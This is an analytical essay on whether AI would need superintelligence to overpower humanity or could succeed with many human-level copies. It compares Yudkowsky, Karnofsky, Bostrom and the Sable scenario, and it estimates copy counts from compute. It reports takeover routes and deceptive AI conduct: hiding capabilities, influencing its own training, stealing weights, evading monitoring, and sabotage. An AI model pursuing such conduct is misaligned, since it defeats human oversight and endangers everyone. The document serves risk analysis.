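# Would AI need superintelligence to overpower humanity, or only enough human-level copies?

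## Two arguments from June 2022

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control of the world from humans. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether and why an AI would come to want power. A separate question is what an AI, or many AIs acting together, would need in order to overpower humanity if they tried. Some writers say the AI would have to think far better than any human, while others say that AIs with the abilities of a skilled person could succeed if there were enough of them and they controlled enough resources.

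Each answer has a well-known text behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks.) Yudkowsky makes the superintelligence argument, that an AI could overpower humanity because it thinks far better than any human. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog, Cold Takes, on 9 June, added the population argument, that AIs no smarter than skilled humans could do it by outnumbering everyone else and having more resources.

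### What Yudkowsky set out to prove

Yudkowsky belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and by his own count he had worked on the problem for twenty-one years when he wrote the list. He wrote for readers who already accepted orthogonality, the idea that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and stay in operation. Other readers, he wrote, needed a different introduction. He described the list's 43 numbered points as a poorly organised list of rants, which he published because otherwise he would have published nothing.

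Their main subject is alignment, which means building an AI whose aims match what people want from it. A misaligned AI competently pursues something its makers did not intend. A malicious person using an obedient AI as a weapon is a different problem, though Karnofsky observed that many people who have trouble taking misalignment seriously instinctively picture this misuse instead.

Yudkowsky set a very low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some huge engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would call alignment solved if anyone survived at all. His thesis is that humanity is not on course to meet even that standard on the first critical try, meaning the first time someone runs an AI able to kill everyone. He was pessimistic because a failure then would leave no second attempt, not because he thought alignment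 was impossible. He guessed that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, and that with a century and unlimited retries they would work out which ideas were sound.

Very little of the list is about whether an AI could win. Most of the points are explanations of why current training methods would fail to produce an aligned system, or complaints about the state of the research field. The main case for the AI's victory is all in the second point, which describes a system clever enough to build its own technology starting from little more than an internet connection. Yet the whole thesis depends on that case, because if a misaligned AI tried to overpower humanity and lost, people could study the failure and try again, and the first try would not be critical.

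### What Karnofsky set out to prove

Karnofsky came to the subject from philanthropy. In 2007 he cofounded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar. He then cofounded Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw billions of dollars in grants, some of them for AI safety. According to the podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he was at first sceptical that AI was either important or risky. The interview also notes that he has a conflict of interest, because his wife is the president of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

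He wrote for sceptics who find the idea of a war between AI and humanity comical. He asked them to assume, for the sake of argument, that people for some strange reason keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then to think through how the fight would go. By "defeat" he meant literally that the AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The post claims only that AIs *could* win. It does not address whether they would try, and he left the question of why they might to later posts.

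Karnofsky thought that this modest claim should already be enough to worry people. He reasoned that very few things could end civilisation if they "tried", and that anyone about to build one ought to explain why it would not be dangerous. In a footnote, he made this conditional on his other arguments, such as that AI able to do most of what people do to advance science could arrive this century. Even then, the ability to end civilisation is little evidence that AI would try. Most armies could overthrow their own governments, and most never do. The post can still establish that AI's motives are worth asking about, because AI may have the means.

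Karnofsky's argument adds to the superintelligence argument rather than refuting it, though people sometimes set the two texts against each other. He opened with a short recap of the superintelligence argument, taken mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* an AI that improves its own design, hacks software across the world, manipulates people, makes money fast, plans better than any human and invents weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky said that readers who found this convincing could skip the next part, where he dropped the assumption of superior intelligence to see whether the danger remained. In a later guide to his posts on Cold Takes, he summed up the result by saying that AI would not need superhuman intelligence, "though this would help". He also told Wiblin and Harris in an interview that one could make the entire case for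 extreme concern on the assumption that AI never becomes smarter than a human, but that he was not ruling out the worries about superintelligence.

The arguments describe two separate ways an AI could win, so a flaw in one doesn't weaken the other. Sharply diminishing returns to intelligence would weaken the argument about a single brilliant system but not the one about many copies, while trouble coordinating the copies would weaken only the latter. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky differ about less capable systems. Yudkowsky wrote of systems that are "passively safe", meaning too weak to do serious harm whatever their goals. If Karnofsky is right, an AI no smarter than the people who made it can leave that category once there are enough copies of it.

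### What counts as human-level, and what counts as winning

Karnofsky had in mind an AI that has no body but can do more or less anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. In this debate, "human-level AI" means such a system, and a "copy" is one running instance of it. Because a trained system is a file, a developer can run as many copies at once as the available computers can support.

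Karnofsky used "human-level" generously. He supposed that each copy might have skills comparable to those of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders (who use mathematical models to trade in financial markets). In the 2023 interview he spoke of AIs as capable as the most capable humans. Such a population would be closer to a country made up entirely of its best professionals than to a random sample of humanity, so some of the force of the population argument comes from the copies' skill rather than their number. An opponent could fairly ask how strong the argument would be if the copies had average ability, or were brilliant at some remote work and hopeless at the rest.

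The usual term for winning is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The entry adds that the advantage is relative to the surroundings, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. It also notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since whoever dominates must perhaps also be secure against every existing or future attack. For example, a group that could wreck civilisation with an engineered disease would not necessarily be able to rule what was left.

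The definition refers to a single agent. One superintelligent system easily fits it, but a few hundred million copies fit only if they act as one, which is why Karnofsky had to include coordination in his premise. He suggested in a footnote that AIs could coordinate simply by opening email accounts and writing to each other. This explains how they could coordinate but not why they would all want to, which is again a question about motive.

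### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three kinds. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for an online reading group on the book, compares them to the ways one baker can be better than another, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's example of a software copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In Bostrom's example, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, but this is an overestimate for a one-metre fall, which takes about 0.45 seconds and would feel like an hour and a quarter. At a million times normal speed, the copy could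 do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. A company is an everyday approximation. No employee of an aircraft manufacturer could design and build an airliner alone, but the firm builds them routinely. *Are corporations superintelligent*, from AISafety.info, points out that companies still fall short, because Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group.

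A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees. This difference in intelligence is separate from speed and numbers. A chimpanzee given a thousand years, or a thousand chimpanzees given one year, would not write assembly instructions for a bookcase, because chimpanzees lack the capacity for complex language. Bostrom suggests that there may be mental capacities that no human has and that would make a comparable difference to whoever had them.

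Speed and numbers are not interchangeable either. The reading-group guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Numbers help most when a job splits into parts that people can do at the same time, and speed helps most when each step has to wait for the one before. Companies and governments show the difference, since they can do far more than any one of their members but usually take far longer to do it.

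This scheme brings the two sides much closer, because a sufficiently large and fast population of human-level AIs is already superintelligent in two of Bostrom's three senses, collective and speed. Bostrom's threshold for the collective form is high, though. He wrote that even a 50 per cent increase in the world's population would fall well short of it. Karnofsky's opening figure of several hundred million copies, about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, would therefore not qualify on numbers alone. The tens or hundreds of billions that Wiblin and Harris mention would be much more likely to qualify, especially if the copies share what they learn and work to a common plan.

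The remaining dispute is about quality of thought, in particular whether taking over the world includes any problem that only a better kind of mind could solve. Bostrom believed that such problems probably exist. He expected them to have many interlocking parts and no way of checking the steps one at a time, so that a crowd could not divide up the work, and he listed some kinds of strategic thinking as candidates. Numbers may not be enough if conquest is like that, but they may well be if it is more like running a very large business and a very large army. Bostrom also argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the other two. On that view, a large population of human-level AIs that failed to win by numbers could still work on designing something smarter, which would turn Karnofsky's scenario into Yudkowsky's.

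### Where the claim about speed comes from

Karnofsky argues from the number of AI copies. He does not claim that they also think much faster than people, although summaries of his post commonly include that claim. He counted the copies and how long a developer could afford to run them, compared the total with human populations and workforces, and then considered the money, hardware and research that so many workers could bring in. Growth is fast in his account because more copies earn more money, which pays for more computers, which run more copies. His argument would not need to change if each copy thought at the pace of an ordinary office worker.

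The claim about speed comes mainly from other people. Bostrom's book bases it on hardware. According to his figures, as given in *Superintelligence 5*, the components of a digital mind would be ten million times faster than neurons and would exchange signals about two million times faster. An AI built from those components would not necessarily reach its conclusions ten million times sooner, since it may need many more steps to get there. Yudkowsky's version concerns learning. The first point in *AGI Ruin* cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He concluded that nobody should expect events to unfold slowly enough for people to react easily.

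The claim about numbers bears on how strong the AIs would be, while the claim about speed bears more on how long people would have to respond. Doubting that the copies would think any faster than humans is therefore not by itself a reason to doubt that they could win.

### Three practical questions

How people could prepare for an AI takeover depends on whether AI would win by thinking better or by being numerous. This affects the warning time, which is the interval between the first clear evidence of danger and the point at which nobody can stop the AIs. A large population of AIs needs data centres, electricity and paying customers, which are hard to hide, whereas Yudkowsky warned that a capable system might conceal how smart it is. It also affects containment, which means keeping an AI's influence on the world within limits that people set and can enforce, because guarding one system that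 may outwit its guards is a different task from policing millions of ordinary ones spread through the economy. Finally, it affects whether anyone would have to carry out what Yudkowsky called a pivotal act, a single large action, done with an AI, that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

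## How superior thinking alone could win

Yudkowsky never set out the superintelligence argument as a formal proof, but the first three points of *AGI Ruin* amount to one:

1. Human ability is not a ceiling. An AI can become far better than people at thinking, and can learn from less evidence than people need (point 1 of the list).
2. An AI that thinks well enough, and has even a modest means of affecting the world, can work its way up to overwhelming power that does not depend on human infrastructure (point 2).
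3. The people on the losing side may see no fight at all (point 2).
4. So if the AI is misaligned on the first critical try, it kills everyone (point 3).

The evidence that human ability is not a ceiling is AlphaZero, which surpassed human players at Go without studying any human games. It did not stall at the human level for lack of better teachers. Yudkowsky accepts that there is some limit to what a mind can learn from a given amount of evidence. On average, the answer to a yes-or-no question can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Even within that limit, twenty well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one possibility from a million.

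The argument depends mostly on the step from thinking to power. Yudkowsky assumes only a "medium-bandwidth" channel to the world, such as an internet connection. His usual example is that an AI could use it to develop nanotechnology, machinery built molecule by molecule. He offers this as a lower bound on what would be possible, so showing that nanotechnology could not work would not refute him, because a cleverer system might find something else.

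He and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, reason similarly in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that if governments somehow secured the internet and every biological laboratory, a superintelligence would find another way to act, probably one that nobody can anticipate today. They may be right, but this claim is very hard to test, because no list of blocked routes could count against it.

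An AI that relies on human infrastructure, such as power stations and chip factories, needs the people who run it until it has replacements. Once it has its own means of production, it no longer has this reason to delay an attack. Yudkowsky describes defeat as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. The argument doesn't depend on this detail, since an AI could also win after a long and obvious war, but people who expect a war also expect to notice when it starts.

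Yudkowsky prefers "cognitive power" to words like "smart" and "intelligent" because he thinks people hear those words as marks of social status, so they imagine a superintelligence as someone with even more university degrees and cannot see why that would be dangerous.

### How much intelligence the argument needs

The AI in this argument sounds vastly superhuman, and by the end it is. But Yudkowsky's third point is about where the danger starts, and he gives five examples of systems that would be capable enough to make a first try critical:

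- a system that can build nanotechnology and has permission to do so;
- a system that can build nanotechnology and can also get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to help;
- a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks;
- a system that can treat people as machinery to be manipulated, and has any two-way contact with them;
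- a system that can improve itself until it can either manipulate people in this way or get nanotechnology built without permission.

Nobody alive can design the nanotechnology that Yudkowsky has in mind, and presumably nobody can operate other people like machines. But skilled people do break into computers and build AI systems more capable than earlier ones. If human-level AI ever exists, human researchers will have built it, and an AI as good as those researchers could continue their work. An AI could therefore cross one of Yudkowsky's thresholds while still roughly as able as a very good human hacker and a very good human AI researcher combined. Karnofsky's argument begins close to this point.

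The threshold may be a little higher than this, for two reasons. The AI would need enough computing power to do the research, which might take more machines than it could hack without anyone noticing. It would also need the smarter system to share its goals. A misaligned AI that builds a successor faces the same alignment problem its makers did, and might lose control of the successor.

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another page of the supplement, defines "superhuman" AI as better than the most competent humans across a wide range of difficult tasks, though perhaps only mildly better. It defines "superintelligent" AI as vastly outstripping human intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that no person or group could compete with such an AI in any practically important domain. They then use the two words mostly interchangeably, which partly hides the difference between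 a mild advantage and an overwhelming one. The second definition comes close to stipulating that a superintelligence would win, so the open questions are whether such a system is possible and how soon it would follow the weaker kind. If AI stayed only mildly superhuman for years, it might well need large numbers of copies to overpower anyone.

### A civilisation of fast thinkers

Yudkowsky wrote the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) long before the list, to convey what a superintelligence would be like. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars start to change in brightness, one star per second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People realise that they are receiving binary data. It stops after about a month and a half, and 4,194,304 bits, then starts again ten years later.

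Each batch of data turns out to be something like a single frame of video from a universe with different physics. Earth's scientists have a decade to think about each frame. The first leaves them with two rival theories. When the second begins to arrive, they learn that the correct theory is the one that treats the frames as flat pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space. They also work out much of how those objects move from the second frame. The third forces a major correction, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Much later, they conclude that their own world is a simulation running on a computer in that universe, and that the beings who built it are not very intelligent.

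Humanity decides to escape, so people pretend to be stupid, study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access and trick one of them into assembling the first piece of a new technology. The time between the aliens' first conversation with the humans and the end is three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI could learn a lot from a small amount of data. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite. He reasoned that a civilisation of clever people with ten years to think about each frame would come up with it, and that even they would be nowhere near the theoretical limit on learning from data.

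The story also gives considerable support to the population argument, because every mind on the winning side is human. Their average IQ of 140 is high, but plenty of real people score that well. In Bostrom's terms, the winning side is a speed superintelligence and a collective one, with almost none of the qualitative advantage that people have over chimpanzees. If the story is a fair model of how an AI would win, then minds of human quality can defeat a civilisation when they have a large enough advantage in other respects.

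However, that advantage is mostly one of time, and the speed-up in the story is extreme. Half a billion years in three days is a speed-up of about 60 billion times, some six thousand times larger than the ten-million-fold difference between electronic components and neurons that Bostrom cited. The amount of labour is more plausible. For most of the story, nine people at a time run the Earth while everybody else lies frozen, which comes to about 4.5 billion person-years of work. Three hundred million copies working at human speed would do as much work in fifteen years. But they would be working in parallel, so they would gain little on problems where each step depends on the one before, and their opponents would have fifteen years to respond instead of three days.

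The aliens are less intelligent than the humans as well as slower. Their greatest scientists may be on the level of human undergraduates, so humanity also has a modest advantage in the quality of its thinking. And since Yudkowsky invented the other universe, he could make its physics as easy to guess as he needed for the plot. The story illustrates well how much a fast civilisation might do with very little data, but it cannot show that real problems would be as easy to solve.

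### Why AI might not stay at the human level for long

If human-level minds can be enough, it matters how long AI would stay at that level. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI discusses "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. He expects such an AI to surpass human scientists immediately or very soon after someone builds it.

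Several of Bensinger's reasons concern the limits of human thinking. People can barely multiply two small multi-digit numbers in their heads, whereas an AI could in principle hold thousands of complicated mathematical structures in its working memory and see how they connect. Scientists are prone to biases and have sometimes taken decades to make technically simple advances. Evolution never selected human brains for their ability to do physics, while engineers can deliberately optimise an AI for it and give it more hardware. Developers also use far more computing power to train a system than to run it, so they would have plenty to spare when training ended, which would also let them run a great many copies. He again cited Go as a precedent, because within a year AI went from being unable to win a single match against the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the strongest.

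He then argued that any one of an AI's possible advantages, such as speed, mathematical ability or the capacity to use more hardware, would be enough for it to surpass human scientists. AI would reach human ability and stay there while society adapted only if none of these advantages mattered.

This is a persuasive reason to doubt that AI will settle at the human level, but a weaker reason to think it will pass through that level quickly. An AI might overtake people in mathematics years before it overtook them in running a laboratory, so there would be no single moment when it passed the human level. Bensinger noted, however, that people outside MIRI also expect the human-level stage to be short. As he understood it, even the gradual scenarios of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, allow little time between human-level scientific ability and superintelligence, with the gradual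 progress coming earlier, in the decades it takes to reach the human level.

Later the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether anyone had laid out the whole case as explicit premises. Bensinger (2023) responded with five in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. The premise about the AI's strength, "High Early Capabilities", is that early STEM-level AGIs will by default become capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone if they want to. By "early" he usually meant within five years of when a developer correctly sees that it could build such a system within a year.

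Bensinger admitted that MIRI had never written a canonical account of why these systems would be so powerful. He referred readers to the first two points of Yudkowsky's list, his own earlier post and comments by Soares. Soares believes that the main obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage is cognition "of a deep and high-quality variety". He wrote that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. He added that someone who understood 90 per cent of how to build a molecular machine would not get 90 per cent of the benefit.

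This comparison is the most direct rejection of the population argument from MIRI in these texts, but it doesn't refute the argument, because Karnofsky's copies correspond to the engineers. A counterexample would have to be a task at which any number of engineers would fail but a smaller amount of better thinking would succeed. Designing molecular machines may be such a task, but Soares asserted this without showing it.

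Bensinger tentatively guessed that there would not be many STEM-level AGIs before one of them could destroy the world. If no single system were strong enough, he expected several to cooperate to do it, and he thought this would hardly change the danger.

### The scenario in the 2025 book

The story of an AI called Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on many copies far more than the 2022 list does. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains Sable and sets it to work overnight on difficult mathematics, using 200,000 graphics processors (the chips that run most AI) for sixteen hours. Sable spends much of the night on its own projects. It finds a way to influence its next round of training, so that later copies will work together and conceal what they can do. Galvanic then sells access to Sable, and companies start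 running copies on their own networks.

The copies steal Sable's underlying files, get hold of 2,000 unmonitored processors and run a central copy there to direct the others. Galvanic also releases a smaller version to the public, unaware that Sable has replaced it with a design of its own. Over the next two months, copies of it earn money as remote freelancers, run scams, befriend lonely people and influence lobbyists. Sable then sabotages rival AI companies and causes a pandemic. As people die, robots fill their jobs and resistance to automation disappears. Three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself. It rapidly becomes a superintelligence and only then develops nanotechnology.

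It is harder to say whether Sable starts near the human level. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion document to a video version of the story, quotes passages that bear on this. On its first night Sable thinks over a trillion thoughts, each a list of 16,384 numbers. Even if each were worth only one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to get through them. Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers that is well beyond human-level mathematics, but it refrains because a proof would attract attention. Yet Sable cannot redesign itself without damaging its own goals, and competent criminals, salespeople and programmers already do much of what it does in the first few months.

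Yudkowsky and Soares also give Sable's copies a shared mind, comparing the processors it runs on to 200,000 brains sharing memories rather than 200,000 people talking to each other. The makers of the video left this out. Their Sable runs as many separate copies, thinks in ordinary text and is closer to a scaled-up version of existing language models. They wanted to show that a dangerous scenario might not require any major breakthrough in how AI systems work. The plot still makes sense without the shared mind, and this version of Sable closely resembles Karnofsky's population of AIs, though a retold story is not evidence that events would go this way.

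The book differs from the 2022 list mainly in the order of events. In the list, superior thinking produces independent technology and then sudden victory. In the book, many coordinated copies gain money, influence and physical machinery over several years, so people have lost most of their ability to resist by the time the superintelligence arrives. Someone who doubted that a superintelligence could invent nanotechnology could still accept the book's account of events before its arrival.

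Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this reads too much into a storytelling choice. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They consider it entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have taken the story straight from its opening to superintelligence. They offer the plot details as illustrations and predict only the ending.

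They also write in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* that it makes little difference to the later stages whether one AI or a collection carries out the plan. Their best guess is still that a qualitative gap, like the one between chimpanzees and people, separates present AI from AI that can develop its own technologies, and that some system will cross it first. But they say their argument does not require this. So their disagreement with Karnofsky is about which route is more likely, since both sides accept that either could work.

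*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a critique whose title abbreviates the book's, goes further, arguing that a large enough collective of AIs would meet the book's definition of a superintelligence. It allows that work extra copies do not help with, such as a system's examination of its own goals, may be an exception. Sable gets stuck on that examination for three years, despite having computers all over the world to use.

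### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The strongest objection to the superintelligence argument is that an AI would need more than thinking. It would have to obtain materials and build factories, which takes time, and its experiments could run only as fast as the chemistry or biology involved. An AI that thought a million times faster than people might spend nearly all of its time waiting for this work to finish.

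Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they give the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster. No vehicle could make it more than three times faster.

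The same arithmetic applies to research. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project and an AI thinks *s* times faster than people, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a human. If thinking was 99 per cent of the work on a project and the rest was waiting, the project finishes about 91 times faster. If thinking was half of the work, it finishes only about twice as fast, and speeding up the AI further would barely help. The overall speedup therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the work is waiting.

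They reply that this share is not fixed, because a better thinker can find ways to wait less. It can notice that old data already contain the answer. It can replace a slow test with a quick one, run many rough tests at once, or combine several experiments into one and separate the results afterwards. Sometimes it can skip the test by building a device that will work whichever theory is true. People already do some of this when failure is expensive. Software engineers try things constantly because their mistakes do little harm, whereas designers of space probes think for a long time and pack as many experiments as they can into each launch.

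Those who argue that superior thinking alone could win cite the Human Genome Project, but it is mixed evidence. The project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, after improved methods allowed it to map most of the genome in the last two years. The better methods made an enormous difference, but the project still took thirteen years instead of fifteen, and a critic could say that the early years were spent developing those methods. The example is weaker because nobody knows how much of that time faster thinking could have saved.

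Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Einstein. They argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for astronomers to test general relativity during the eclipse of 1919, since the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. This is fair, and it shows that a good enough theorist can get more from old observations, but other people had to make those observations first. Similarly, the humans in *That Alien Message* learn a great deal from the aliens' physics papers, and so from experiments that the aliens carried out. In the list, Yudkowsky mocks critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, which the AI system AlphaFold 2 has since largely done. But AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out.

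A similar objection applies to AlphaZero. It could play against itself as many times as needed, and Go on a computer follows exactly the same rules as a real game. Bensinger acknowledged in the MIRI post that the physical world, unlike a Go board, is too complex to simulate in full detail. AlphaZero's success at Go is therefore little evidence of how far an AI could get where experiments are limited and imperfect.

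Thinking can therefore replace much experimentation where people have already gathered the data or where a simulation is accurate, but it can do much less about things that nobody has measured. Nobody knows which kind of problem a takeover would present. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has proposed investigating this by choosing a physical technology, specifying how many AI workers there are and how fast they run, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. It observed that almost nobody was doing so. Until someone does, Yudkowsky's confidence that an AI would find this step easy is a judgement not supported by a quantitative estimate, as is anyone's confidence that it would take decades.

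A related objection is that an AI may be unable to become superintelligent just by thinking inside a data centre. Perhaps nobody gets good at solving problems without working on real ones, which come only from slow and expensive contact with the world. Forethought, another research organisation, investigated a version of this worry, that AI training would run short of data because collecting examples of every job could take years or decades. It looked hard for a strong bottleneck of this kind and ended up sceptical that any would stop progress from accelerating. If Forethought is wrong, superintelligence would have to come from AIs already at work throughout the economy, which is the sort of population Karnofsky describes.

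Such delays protect people only if they notice the danger and use the time. An AI that nobody suspects can wait for its experiments, as Sable does. Meanwhile it can make money, break into computers and persuade people, which takes few new experiments and no new physics. An AI that relied on these methods would still depend on human infrastructure, and the number of copies running would partly determine how much it could do.

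## How many human-level copies could be run

The population argument depends on how many copies of the first human-level AI a developer could run with the computing power used to create it. Published estimates range from about 20,000 to several hundred million, mainly because their authors disagree about how much computing power one copy would use.

### Why training costs more than running

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and it handles text in pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. To produce one token, a computer does about 2 FLOP (arithmetic operations) for each parameter the model uses, one multiplication and one addition. In training, the computer does the same for each token of the training text, then does about 4 more FLOP per parameter to work out how to change the model to predict that token better, for a total of about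 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

Training therefore costs only about three times as much per token as running the model. Training costs so much more overall because developers train large models on trillions of tokens, whereas one person's reading, writing and thinking comes to perhaps a few hundred thousand tokens a day. The developer also pays for training only once, however many copies it runs. Karnofsky compared this to Windows, which was expensive to develop but costs each user very little to run.

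### Karnofsky's calculation

If a developer spends as much computing on running an AI as it spent on training it, the number of copies follows from a short formula:

copy-years = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per copy × 3.15 × 10⁷)

A copy-year is one copy running for one year, and 3.15 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year.

Karnofsky based his inputs on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing a transformative AI would need by comparing it with the human brain and other biological systems. In a footnote to his post on Cold Takes, he assumed that the AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and that each copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. He noted that this is more than a thousand times the number of people who work for Intel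 or Google, and more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces.

The result moves in direct proportion to each input, so a tenfold change in either one changes the number of copies tenfold:

| Training FLOP | 10¹³ FLOP per second per copy | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per copy | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 300 million | 30 million | 3 million |
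| 10³⁰ | 3 billion | 300 million | 30 million |
| 10³¹ | 30 billion | 3 billion | 300 million |

Karnofsky chose both inputs to fit an AI that arrives fairly soon, around 2036. He assumed that running the AI takes about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training compute is about ten times her central estimate of the compute available in 2036, and is on the low side of what one of her methods suggested the AI would need. He noted that her central assumptions would give an even larger population. Her median for training was about 10³⁵ FLOP, which is enough for about 3 trillion copy-years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but nobody could afford such a training run for a long time.

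A human-level AI that arrived much earlier would probably have fewer copies. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) projected that the leading company's largest training run would reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2027. If a run of that size produced a human-level AI, and each copy needed as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, the computing used for training could run about 6 million copies for a year.

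The two inputs also tend to rise together, because larger training runs usually produce larger models, which need more computing power to run. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, is to increase a model's size and its training data by the same factor. Under this rule, a training run a hundred times larger produces a model that needs ten times as much computing power to run, so the number of copies grows tenfold rather than a hundredfold. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* likewise concludes that a developer that reaches human level with a smaller training run will be able to run fewer copies on the computers it used for training.

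How many copies run at once depends on how quickly the developer uses its copy-years. If training took a hundred days and the developer then ran copies on all the same machines, about 1.2 billion could run at once, and in another hundred days they would use as much computing as the training did. A developer that rented its machines would need to raise the money a second time, but this would probably not be hard, since investors would have good reason to fund an AI that could do skilled work.

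### Counting tokens instead

One can also estimate the number of copies without guessing how much computing a human-level mind needs. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from any published estimate.

If training a model takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running it takes 2, a developer that uses equal computing for each gets three tokens of output for every token of training data, whatever the model's size. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens could therefore produce 45 trillion tokens with the same amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that humans think at about 380 words a minute, which is around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 60 million in a year of 250 working days. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens is equivalent to 750,000 worker-years.

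Karnofsky's figure is about four hundred times larger. A copy can work day and night, so one copy-year equals about four human working years. Adjusting for this slight difference in units widens the gap.

Most of the gap comes from the amount of training data. Karnofsky set the computing needed to run a copy independently of the computing used for training, so in his formula a larger training run always means more copies. In the token calculation, the number of copies grows only with the amount of training data. To use 10³⁰ FLOP on only 15 trillion tokens, a developer would have to train a model with about 11 quadrillion parameters. Each copy would then need hundreds of times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed.

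A sensible developer wouldn't build such a lopsided model. The Chinchilla scaling rule is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter, which for a run of 10³⁰ FLOP means about 90 trillion parameters and 1.8 quadrillion tokens. Using another 10³⁰ FLOP to run that model would provide about 90 million worker-years, much closer to Karnofsky's figure. But 1.8 quadrillion tokens is 120 times the amount in the illustration, and developers may not be able to find that much useful text. If they can't, bigger training budgets will improve the copies without increasing their number.

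Both methods count only operations, so they somewhat underestimate the hardware needed to run a model. Chips running a model spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch AI assumed that they achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their theoretical speed. Dean assumed 30 to 40 per cent for a company's computing as a whole. Developers can recover some of the loss by using less precise arithmetic, which does less harm when running a model than when training one, or by training a smaller model to imitate the large one.

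### How reinforcement learning changes the ratio

The illustration covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This can add a huge amount of computing to training without making the model any bigger, so running the model takes no more computing per token than before. The computing used for training would then be enough to run more copies.

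Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI reportedly used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. With that split, the 750,000 worker-years in the illustration would become 1.5 million. Dean expected that by 2027 at least 90 per cent of the leading company's training computing would be used after pre-training. If pre-training were only a tenth of a model's total training computing, the figure would be 7.5 million.

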